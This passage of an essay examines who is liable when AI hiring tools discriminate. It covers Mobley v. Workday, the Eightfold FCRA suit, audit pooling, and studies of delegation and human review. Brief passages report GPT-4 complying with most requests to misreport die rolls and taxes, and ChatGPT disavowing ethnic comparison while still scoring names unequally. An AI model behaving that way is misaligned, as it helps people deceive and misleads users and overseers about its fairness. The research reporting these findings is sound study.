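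Some of these powers are better evidence of control than others. The power to cancel the contract is weak evidence, because every customer can stop buying from a supplier. The Restatement describes a principal as someone who can give further instructions once the work has begun. An employer that can set the tool to ignore career breaks for one vacancy, or move a candidate from red to green, comes much closer to that description. Whether the vendor is the employer's agent may therefore depend on what the particular contract and the tool's settings allow.

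The applicants' theory would also fail if they showed that customers had too much control. If customers specified exactly how the tool ranks people, Workday would resemble a spreadsheet company and would not be liable. The theory requires a vendor that follows its customers' general instructions but uses its own judgment on the details. Many screening services fit this description, so the applicants can probably answer the control objection, but no appeals court has yet ruled on it in this case.

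Where a recruiter reviews the vendor's recommendations, Chang thinks the vendor's status should depend on how the recruiter uses them. The vendor would be an agent if recruiters almost never reject its recommendations, because it has then in effect made the decision, but not if they treat the recommendations as one input among several. In the example of 1,000 applications, the vendor would have a much weaker defence for the 600 red candidates, whose files the manager barely looked at, than for the 150 green ones. Careful review by the customer would therefore protect both companies, though the vendor does not control how careful that review is.

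If the employer runs the model itself, applicants can sue only the employer, even though it has delegated its judgment to a machine. According to Chang, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download does not become the agent of an employer that installs it, because the employer has not engaged the developer to do anything.

### The 1.1 billion applications

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of a collective of other applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. The order does not decide whether a "good" match counts as a recommendation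 or only a "strong" one does.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". At this first stage, the court relies mainly on the allegations, and the only consequence is that possible members of the collective receive a notice and can choose to join. The court looks at the evidence later, when the defendant can ask it to break up the collective.

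Workday objected that the group was far too large, saying that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period. That quotation comes from the court's order, but Chang gives the same figure for applications "processed", which would include successful ones.

The figure counts applications, not people, and Mobley alone sent more than 100. It also includes applications from people under 40 and applications to employers that never switched on an AI feature, so it does not measure the size of the collective under either description. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored these limits, and said that a large number of alleged victims was no reason to leave them uninformed.

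Two months later, she added applicants whom HiredScore's features had scored or screened, although Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product built on different technology. As Chang reads the order, it covers a customer's applicants unless Workday can prove that it gave that customer no scores or rankings, or that the customer did not screen or score anyone with the AI features.

Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to their lawyers' press release, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks, 2026). More than 15,000 people joined, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, while Workday had warned of "potentially hundreds of millions". The number who joined is weak evidence of how many people the tools affected, because people had to hear about the case, recognise that it concerned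 them and act to join. Experts cited in the Reuters report think lawsuits over these tools are rare partly because many applicants don't know that employers use them.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday's most serious challenge to the age claim is its argument that the federal age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have agreed with that reading. Lin rejected it in March 2026, when she allowed some of the claims in a third version of the complaint and sent others back for correction. Workday then asked to take the question straight to the appeals court. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a running list of reports on the case, recorded in early July that she refused because an appeal then would not move the case forward. If an appeals court sides with Workday on this question, the federal age collective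 will lose its legal basis even if Workday is an agent. The federal race and disability claims would survive because they rest on other statutes.

Maatman and colleagues report that in May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data from the applicants because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that this did not waive its right to keep the data confidential. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still refuse to show applicants the results. It would have more difficulty relying on those results at trial without disclosing them.

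Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. In the 2025 order, Lin had expected that Workday could probably obtain the data, since its contracts allow access under a court order. Beeler decided that this exception for court orders does not give Workday control of the data, because Workday has no right to demand it from its customers. Some customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work the problem out together.

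This is a practical difficulty of suing a vendor. When one employer builds and runs its own tool, the scores, CVs and hiring results are in one place. Here the applicants have to gather that evidence from companies that each refer them to another. Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it files with federal agencies. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so those reports may help show what it knew about disparities.

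In June the claims under California's discrimination law survived too. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the applicants allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that this was enough to apply California law even to people who live elsewhere. She also held that the applicants need not first show that a Workday customer such as Unum or Hewlett Packard broke the law, because under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as the direct employer, because the applicants did not have permission to add it.

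In September the applicants asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Unlike a collective, a class normally includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. On 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked her to break up the age collective. She is due to hold a hearing on class certification in March 2027.

### One tool in place of thousands of managers

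The dispute over the class depends largely on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). About 1.5 million women sought to sue Walmart together over pay and promotion decisions, which the company left mostly to local managers. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class because they had no common question whose answer would settle all their claims at once. Each woman would have asked why she was passed over, and thousands of managers using their own discretion could have had different reasons.

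The Court said the result would be different if an employer used a "biased testing procedure". Everyone who took the test could challenge it together, because whether the test is biased has the same answer for all of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted that passage in 2025. A scoring tool resembles such a test more than it resembles a manager's discretion, since it applies one model to every applicant. Employers often buy these tools to make hiring more consistent, but that consistency also makes it easier for rejected applicants to sue together.

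Workday replies that its customers did not all use the same tool in the same way. The case concerns three features. One matches skills, another grades how well an application fits a job, and a third searches an employer's database for past applicants who might suit a current vacancy. Workday says most of its customers have never used the skills-matching feature, according to the Reuters report on Boursorama. In its brief, Workday argues that a class action has to produce common answers and not only common questions, and that the four named applicants have not shown that Workday made hiring decisions for its customers. According to Hoff (2026), Workday's main point is that the tools did not affect the applicants in the same way.

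In 2025 Lin was not persuaded by this kind of argument. She said a discriminatory policy almost always affects some parts of an organisation more than others, and that applicants could still prove its net effect with statistics. She was ruling on allegations then, but she needs evidence to certify a class. If the class seeks damages, she must also find that the common questions outweigh the individual ones.

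The net effect could also hurt the applicants. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each receives 1,000 applications from people over 40 and 1,000 from younger people.

| | Over 40, recommended | Under 40, recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 1.50 |
| Both together | 400 (20%) | 400 (20%) | 1.00 |

The older applicants at employer A have strong evidence of adverse impact, but it disappears when the employers' figures are combined. Pooling also hid adverse impact in the real vendor's recommendations that the Stanford HAI researchers studied. Under the reasoning in *Teal*, good results for older applicants at employer B should not excuse the tool's results at A. The applicants could ask for separate groups for each feature or type of job, but each split would reduce the advantage of suing one vendor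 over one tool.

The court must also find that the applicants' lawyers are capable of representing everyone in the class. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. If she refuses to certify a class for that reason, or because customers used the tools too differently, it will not mean that the tools are fair. The named applicants could continue with their own claims, but others would have to sue separately, which few people can afford.

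### A report compiled by a third party

The Fair Credit Reporting Act offers a way to hold a vendor liable without proving discrimination or that the vendor acted as the employer's agent. Congress passed it in 1970 to regulate companies that collect information about people and sell reports on them. It applies to reports used for employment as well as credit, which is why employers in the United States ask for written permission before ordering a background check.

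The Act covers a "consumer reporting agency", a business that for a fee regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The information can concern someone's character or personal characteristics and need not be financial. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must investigate when someone disputes an entry. Before rejecting an applicant because of a report, an employer must give her a copy of it and a description of her rights.

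The Act does not cover an employer's own assessment, because no third party supplies a report. Suppose two employers give the same applicant a score of 41, one using a model its own engineers built and the other paying a vendor to evaluate her. The first employer has no duties under the Act. If the vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency, the second has to show her the report before rejecting her, and she can correct a mistake while the job is still open.

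In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, applicants are testing whether the Act applies to AI assessments. They also rely on a California statute about investigative reports on consumers. They filed the case on 20 January 2026 in the California Superior Court for Contra Costa County, and their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC. Chang, writing in September 2026, describes the complaint and reports no ruling.

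Chang suggests that the lawyers avoided the agency theory because Eightfold only recommends candidates to a recruiter, and so has less influence on the decision than Workday is alleged to have. That would be sensible, because under the Fair Credit Reporting Act it does not matter who made the final decision or whether the recruiter read the CV carefully, as long as an outside company supplied a report for use in hiring.

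The applicants will probably have the most trouble showing that Eightfold supplies reports at all. A vendor can argue that it only provides software, and that the employer evaluates the candidates by running that software on the applications it has received. This argument is weaker if the vendor adds information beyond what the applicant sent. A company that wilfully breaks the Act owes each person between $100 and $1,000, even if that person proves no financial loss. For the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, that comes to between $100,000 and $1 million.

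### Who pays in the end

An indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover certain losses of another, lets a vendor and its customer decide who bears the cost of a lawsuit. Chang says that Workday already negotiates such clauses with its more than 10,000 customers, and uses this to answer the objection that liability would cripple the software industry. Staffing agencies and outside recruiters have faced liability as agents for decades and are still in business. In Chang's view, the law should hold whoever makes the decision responsible, and contracts can then divide the cost.

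An indemnity clause does not change whom an applicant can sue. If she wins against the employer, the employer has to pay her and then recover what it can from the vendor under their contract. Suppose a claim costs an employer $2 million, and the vendor has promised to cover it but has capped its liability at a year's fees of $150,000. The employer pays the remaining $1.85 million. An indemnity clause can also require the employer to cover the vendor's losses, for example if the employer changed the settings that caused the problem.

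Large employers can bargain over these terms, but a firm with 40 staff will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Under an indemnity, the vendor can repay a fine or a settlement where the law allows it, but the employer still has to notify applicants, keep records and have a person review the decision. The applicants in *Mobley* have found it hard to get either the vendor's data or its validation studies, so an employer preparing for a lawsuit probably needs a right to both at least as much as it needs an indemnity.

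## Practical reasons regulators look harder at delegated judgments

An employer or vendor is held accountable for an unfair tool only if someone investigates or sues. A regulator with few staff has practical reasons to investigate delegated decisions first. Many employers may use the same tool to screen applicants, so a single investigation can cover them all, and the tool leaves records that a manager's private judgment does not. The employer may also be unable to explain the result, or may hope that someone else takes the blame. The evidence for these reasons is stronger than the evidence that they lead to more investigations.

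### One vendor's results at 156 employers

The largest study of a hiring tool in use is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It analysed records from pymetrics, a company whose hiring tests are online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Stanford HAI's article on pooled results is based on this study.

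Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. The average position received 2,404 applications, and the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. The researchers treated the others as rejected because nobody could read so many applications, but the researchers did not see what the employers did next.

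They flagged a position for adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. They also corrected for testing hundreds of positions, since some would otherwise have been flagged by chance alone.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
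| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 26% that Stanford HAI gives for Black applicants is a share of their applications. The share of people who applied to at least one such position is almost a third.

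The position counts include only jobs for which at least 30 applicants stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants did not. The researchers therefore expect they underestimated the number of people affected. That seems likely, although nobody knows whether those who left the question blank received similar scores.

These disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. An employer could have asked pymetrics about bias, received a truthful answer about the company's efforts to remove it, and still been hiring for one of the positions the researchers flagged.

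A biased model repeats the same error for every applicant it screens, while a biased manager affects applicants at only one firm, and usually not all of them. The vendor also keeps the results for all its clients together, so a regulator with access to the pymetrics records could have checked 156 employers without visiting any of them.

A vendor's scale makes it an efficient target for regulators, but the researchers found these disparities in records that pymetrics agreed to share. They recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to get such data from vendors. The workforce reports that large US employers already file cannot replace this data, because they contain totals for each employer and do not show what happened to one applicant at several firms. The federal agency that collects those reports is also under orders to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

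### How opposite disparities cancel

Even with all of a vendor's records, a regulator can miss a problem by combining them. For example, one tool might screen applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, with 200 Black and 200 white applicants for each job.

| | Black, recommended | White, recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 140 (70%) | 100 (50%) | 0.71 |
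| Finance | 60 (30%) | 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, the warehouse job against white applicants and the finance job against Black applicants. The combined figures look perfectly equal. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap. For the finance job, the researchers' test gives

z = (0.50 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 4.1

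where 0.40 is the recommendation rate for all 400 finance applicants. Anything above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about one time in 20.

A Black applicant who wanted the finance job gains nothing from the warehouse results, so it makes sense to check each job separately, as the US guidelines call for employers to do. But the guidelines are written for a single employer and do not cover how to treat a vendor that screens applicants for 156 employers.

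The pooled pymetrics figures probably looked acceptable mostly because positions with adverse impact were combined with many others where the gap was small. Opposite disparities as sharp as those in the example were rare, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Grouping the positions by occupation hid the problem almost as well. The combined ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering.

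New York City's bias-audit rules make this mistake easy. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers before calculating the ratios. The pymetrics ratios calculated that way, 0.90 and 0.91, would look fine in a published audit. Employers' compliance with the law is also weak, but even an employer that complied fully could publish a reassuring ratio.

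### Rejected by every employer

Sharing a vendor can also lead employers to reject the same person repeatedly. If an applicant applied for a second job within 330 days, pymetrics reused her earlier game results. Two models that gave similar weight to her risk-taking would tend to produce the same result. Employers shared 42 of the models with at least one other company, so an applicant who failed at one of those companies would get exactly the same score at the other.

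Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. Some people would fail everywhere by chance, so the researchers estimated how many to expect if the decisions were independent. They compared how often a single applicant failed at three firms with how often three different applicants, one at each firm, would all fail.

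As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people applying for four jobs would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03), and about 1 in 6,000 people applying for ten would be rejected from all ten. The researchers based their estimate on the actual rejection rate at each position. The observed share of applicants rejected everywhere was higher than that estimate for every number of applications they examined.

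They then ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms between 2019 and 2021. The number of applicants whom every firm ignored was almost exactly the number expected if the firms had decided independently. Some of those firms probably used software too, but they are unlikely to have all used the same vendor.

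The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. If someone has a poor work record, four recruiters working separately may all reject her for the same good reason, and the results would look like those of a shared tool. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Their comparison shows that repeated rejection is not inevitable, but it cannot show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from using one vendor.

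The researchers also tested whether the people rejected everywhere had simply applied for the wrong jobs. They sampled 1,000 applicants and obtained results for 939 on 495 models, including models for jobs they had not applied for. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited the simulation to plausible alternatives. An applicant needed 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

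*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines which candidates ultimately get jobs, not just which ones pass screening. Suppose two employers each have ten vacancies, and the same 40 people apply to both. If both employers use one tool that passes half the applicants, 20 people reach a human recruiter. If they use two unrelated tools that each pass half, about 30 people reach at least one recruiter. Using different tools lets more people reach a recruiter, which is valuable if the tools make mistakes, but the employers hire 20 people either way.

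Repeated rejection is the harm most closely tied to employers sharing a vendor, and the one regulators can do the least about. If 25 employers reject an applicant because she plays the games cautiously, she has no discrimination claim unless cautious play is linked to a protected trait.

### When nobody at the employer knows the reason

An employer that rejects an applicant itself can usually explain why. If a vendor supplied only a score, such as 41, the employer may be unable to explain it when the applicant asks. The resulting dispute can last for years, as it did for an Austrian customer who failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract.

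She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, to explain its logic. The company appealed, claiming trade secrecy. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had neither explained the assessment nor justified its refusal. Her attempt to enforce that decision failed at first because the city of Vienna considered the company's earlier disclosures sufficient, even though it had told her nothing more since the ruling.

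The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that the company told a woman whose credit it had assessed that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested very good credit, but the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert concluded that she needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check the calculation.

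The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set a standard that is easier for an ordinary person to use. The company has to tell her which of her data it used and how, in terms she can understand, and it cannot refuse because the system is complicated. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation does not meet this standard. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company would also have to account for any difference between the score it showed her and the one that lost her the contract. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, makes clear that the Austrian court still had to decide the dispute.

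A comparable explanation for a job applicant who scored 41 might say that without the two-year gap in her CV, she would have scored 55 and received an amber rating. She could then point out that she had been on parental leave. An employer that sees only the score cannot give this explanation unless the vendor runs her application again without the gap.

This duty subjects delegated decisions to more legal scrutiny than decisions a manager makes alone. The CJEU based it on a provision about automated decisions, so a manager who reads a CV and rejects the applicant on a hunch does not owe her this kind of explanation. But the applicant has to suspect automation before she can ask for one, and the judgment is about credit, so a vendor may still contest how far it applies to hiring.

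A manager would not necessarily give a better explanation. She may say that the candidate "lacked leadership experience" and sincerely believe it, even if the candidate's accent or age influenced her. Nobody can repeat the interview without the accent or age to see whether her decision would change. Someone with access to a tool can run that kind of test, so the tool's decisions may be easier to explain accurately, even if nobody at the employer understands how it works.

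### Where the blame goes after delegation

Employers may also delegate decisions partly to avoid blame. If that works, regulators have a reason to pursue the employer even when the people affected blame someone else.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this with students in Zurich, who played for real money in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. A could also let B choose the split. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair split could give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

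In another version, A could hand the choice to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. The table shows the average number of points players took from A and B after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, who could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A, who could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
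| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A avoided about 69% of the punishment by letting B make the unfair choice. B took most of the blame, even though A had the same interest in the outcome and could have guaranteed a fair split. Players in A's role seem to have anticipated this, since 17% delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when punishment was possible. In a version with ten rounds, A still avoided most of the punishment, and delegation became more common over time.

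The die is the closest thing in the experiment to a machine. Delegating to it reduced A's punishment by only about 36%, less than delegating to a person did. But B made no decision in that version and received little of the punishment A avoided. The total taken from A and B stayed at about five points with a human delegate but fell from 5.0 to 3.7 with the die, so some of the blame disappeared instead of moving to someone else.

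If people treat hiring software as these students treated the die, rejected applicants will blame the employer less without blaming anyone else much more. They may then complain less, and a regulator that waits for complaints would hear about fewer cases. This counts against the idea that outsourcing a decision attracts attention, at least from the people it harms. The comparison is limited because hiring software, unlike a die, is designed to prefer certain people. The students also knew exactly who had made each choice, which applicants rarely do.

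Having someone else announce an unfair decision can increase blame rather than shift it. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how money would be divided. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the unfair news. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokesperson's style of delivery. An employer that makes its own decisions but lets a vendor send the rejection emails may therefore annoy people more than if it sent them itself.

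### Vague instructions to a machine

Delegation may also change what people ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of honesty in which participants privately saw ten die rolls and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a one, up to six cents for a six, and could lie without being caught. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

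In their first experiment, with 597 people, the share who acted honestly depended heavily on how they gave the machine its instructions:

- About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.
- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if I roll a two, report a six".
- About half were honest when they chose example data to train the machine.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

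A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same results.

The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A participant who moved it one notch counted as a partial cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to the other end. The pattern also held when the researchers measured how much people over-reported instead of sorting them into categories.

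Neither this experiment nor Bartling and Fischbacher's studied hiring, but the dial resembles an instruction to "find people like our best performers". An employer can give this instruction without saying that it would prefer younger staff, even if its best performers are all under 35. The EEOC accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of setting age limits in its software, a rule that investigators could point to. A vague goal leaves no such rule, so a regulator would have to examine who gets rejected.

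How vague an instruction is may matter more than whether a machine receives it. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write ordinary sentences to a human or a machine, they found no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more. Compliance differed more. In the die-roll task, people carried out 42% of the requests to cheat fully, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a similar task about tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Newer models may refuse more often. But using a tool that simply complies removes the chance that a recruiter will object to an improper instruction or report it, which could stop the practice or bring it to a regulator's attention.

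Other research suggests that delegation can improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people became more cooperative after delegating in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on the task and the instructions. These experiments therefore give regulators a reason to check what an employer asked its tool to do, but they are weak evidence that the employer asked for anything improper.

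### Running the same application twice

Suppose an applicant named Fatima believes that a tool rejected her because of her name. An investigator can resubmit her application under the name Emma. If nothing else has changed and the score rises from 41 to 58, the name made the difference. The investigator cannot test a manager's past decision this way, because the manager now knows that someone is asking about the case and has already read the first CV.

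Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, ran this kind of test on ChatGPT in June 2023. He paired each of 1,920 real job vacancies from Belgium with 18 CVs that were identical except for the name, which suggested one of nine ethnic identities and either a man or a woman. ChatGPT rated how likely it was to invite each candidate to an interview, on a scale from 1 to 100. Rating all 34,560 combinations took about eight hours.

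The ratings varied with the names. Ethnic differences were larger than gender differences, and they appeared mainly in jobs with good conditions or demanding language requirements. Lippens tested GPT-3.5, which newer models replaced long ago, so his results are weak evidence about current tools. The method is still useful, and it has an advantage over sending fictitious CVs to recruiters. Recruiters may notice two identical applications, so researchers have to vary the details, which can affect the result. ChatGPT rated each CV with no memory of the others, which avoids this problem.

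He also found that asking a tool about its own fairness can be misleading. When he told ChatGPT to compare two nearly identical candidates by ethnicity, it refused and said this would be inappropriate. But it rated them differently when he entered them one at a time, which is how a recruiter would probably use it.

A rerun works only if the investigator can use the version that made the decision, since vendors update their models. Some tools also give slightly different answers each time, so one changed score proves little unless the test is repeated. The vendor also has to grant access. Bommasani and colleagues had the pymetrics data until the end of 2025 under an agreement with the company, and they worry that publishing their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing. In *Mobley*, the applicants have so far failed to get Workday's own bias tests.

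Changing an applicant's name does not detect every kind of bias either. The models behind the pymetrics games did not use names, so this test would have found nothing, yet some positions still had adverse impact. An investigator needs the results for each group as well as a way to rerun individual cases.

Testability can also help an employer that uses software. If the employer changes the names on 1,000 applications and no score moves, it has good evidence that the tool does not respond to names. A manager accused of bias based on names can offer only her word and her record. If the test reveals a problem, the vendor can change the model and rerun the same applications to check whether the change worked. Being easier to investigate is therefore a disadvantage mainly for employers with bad tools, although an employer cannot know whether its tool is bad until someone tests it.

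### The managers nobody tests

The evidence is mixed on whether software usually makes worse employment decisions than the people it replaces, and some of it favours the software. Closer scrutiny of software would make sense if its decisions were usually worse.

Lippens cites a worldwide analysis of experiments in which researchers sent employers similar CVs under different names. Candidates whose names suggested an ethnic or racial minority received 29% fewer positive responses on average. The reduction was 41% for Arab names and 8% for Hispanic names. A tool that recommended minority candidates 29% less often than others would have a ratio of 0.71 and fail the four-fifths rule. The pooled ratio for Black applicants at pymetrics was 0.90.

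Those two figures are not directly comparable. The CV experiments hold qualifications constant, so the gap measures how employers respond to a name. The pymetrics ratio compares real applicants, who may differ in other ways, and pooling makes it look better. Bommasani and colleagues offer a somewhat closer comparison. Kline and his colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions they tested, while 10.6% of positions at pymetrics showed adverse impact. The two studies still define the problem differently, so the numbers do not show that the tool was worse than ordinary recruitment.

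Field studies compare software and human judgment more directly. Lippens describes a 2022 study by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening reduced the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with recruiters who read the CVs themselves. According to Bommasani and colleagues, work by Cowgill and by Hoffman, Kahn and Li suggests that employers that follow algorithmic recommendations can find better or less conventional candidates. They also cite Bursell and Roumbanis, who found that decisions at a large company were more discriminatory when made with algorithmic recommendations than when made by humans alone. The results seem to depend on the tool, the job and how recruiters use the recommendation, so neither software nor human judgment should be presumed better in general.

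Rules that apply only to software can therefore push employers toward screening methods with larger disparities. Suppose a New York employer's tool has a ratio of 0.78, while its recruiters would produce a ratio of 0.71 if they screened the same applicants without it. The law requires the employer to have the tool audited and to publish the 0.78. If the employer is embarrassed by that figure and goes back to manual screening, it no longer needs an audit, and its minority applicants do worse.

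General discrimination law still covers the recruiters, and in principle an applicant could challenge the 0.71 as well, but she would have a harder time building the case. Each recruiter may have had different reasons, a problem that defeated the Walmart employees' class action, and nobody can rerun last year's decisions with the names changed. Regulators could reduce the incentive to abandon a better tool by requiring the same selection-rate figures from employers that screen by hand. An employer that already records who applied and who reached an interview could calculate these figures without applicant-scoring software.

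## What reviewers do when they see an AI recommendation

Employers often have software make a recommendation and a person make the decision. Laws on human review assume that this person can catch the software's mistakes, but studies testing that assumption have had mixed results. In one experiment, people repeated the software's bias almost exactly. Recruiters at a Danish recruitment agency seem to have corrected part of their software's bias. In another experiment, professionals overruled the software so often that it cost them money.

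### Equally good candidates and a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose candidates when a tool favours one racial group in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They analysed the choices of 528 US-based members of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were not recruiters, and they most commonly reported a small amount of experience hiring or managing staff.

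In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. The 16 occupations ranged from nurse practitioner and sales engineer to housekeeper and usher. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, according to earlier ratings from other people. Two of the four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which participants could tell from the names and clubs on the CVs. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

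Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the next three, which came in random order, the recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations rather than having an AI system read the CVs. They took the moderate bias from a separate test in which three real language models had preferred white candidates, and they also tested the opposite bias. In the severe version, the tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

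The table covers 1,526 scenarios. It shows how often the tool favoured white candidates and how often the researchers' statistical model estimates that people did.

| Recommendations | Tool, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | Tool, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
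| Moderate, against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the tool's recommendations were moderately biased, people favoured white candidates about as often as the tool did, though a few of these shifts in their choices were not statistically significant. They departed noticeably from the tool only when the bias was severe, and even then they followed it in roughly nine out of ten shortlists for high-status jobs.

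That 90% is easy to misread, because it counts shortlists and not candidates. Take 100 shortlists for high-status jobs, 90 with two white candidates and one non-white candidate, and ten the other way round. Each scenario offered two qualified candidates from each group, so

- white candidates' selection rate = (90 × 2 + 10 × 1) ÷ 200 = 95%
- non-white candidates' selection rate = (90 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 200 = 55%
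- ratio = 55 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.58

The ratio is far below the four-fifths rule's 0.80 threshold, although a person chose every candidate. Without recommendations, it would have been about 1.

The experiment probably made people more willing to follow the tool than they would be at work. The candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation and could sensibly use it to break a tie. An individual reviewer loses nothing by doing this, but if all of an employer's reviewers do it, the employer ends up with a ratio of 0.58. The round without recommendations always came first, which could have affected the comparison, but this seems unlikely to explain the result. The neutral recommendations were mixed in random order with the others, and people's choices were balanced there too. All the candidates had men's names, so the experiment provides no evidence about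 how people treat female candidates.

### Following advice that people rate as poor

Participants who later rated the recommendations as poor were still strongly influenced by them. In this group, severe bias against white candidates in the recommendations reduced the probability of a mostly white shortlist for a high-status job by about 45 percentage points.

The effect was more uneven among people who said the recommendations had not been important to them. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes, such as favoring white candidates for high-status jobs, moved their choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias that ran against the stereotypes moved them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious. Reviewers may therefore miss biases they don't expect, even when they watch for the ones they have heard about.

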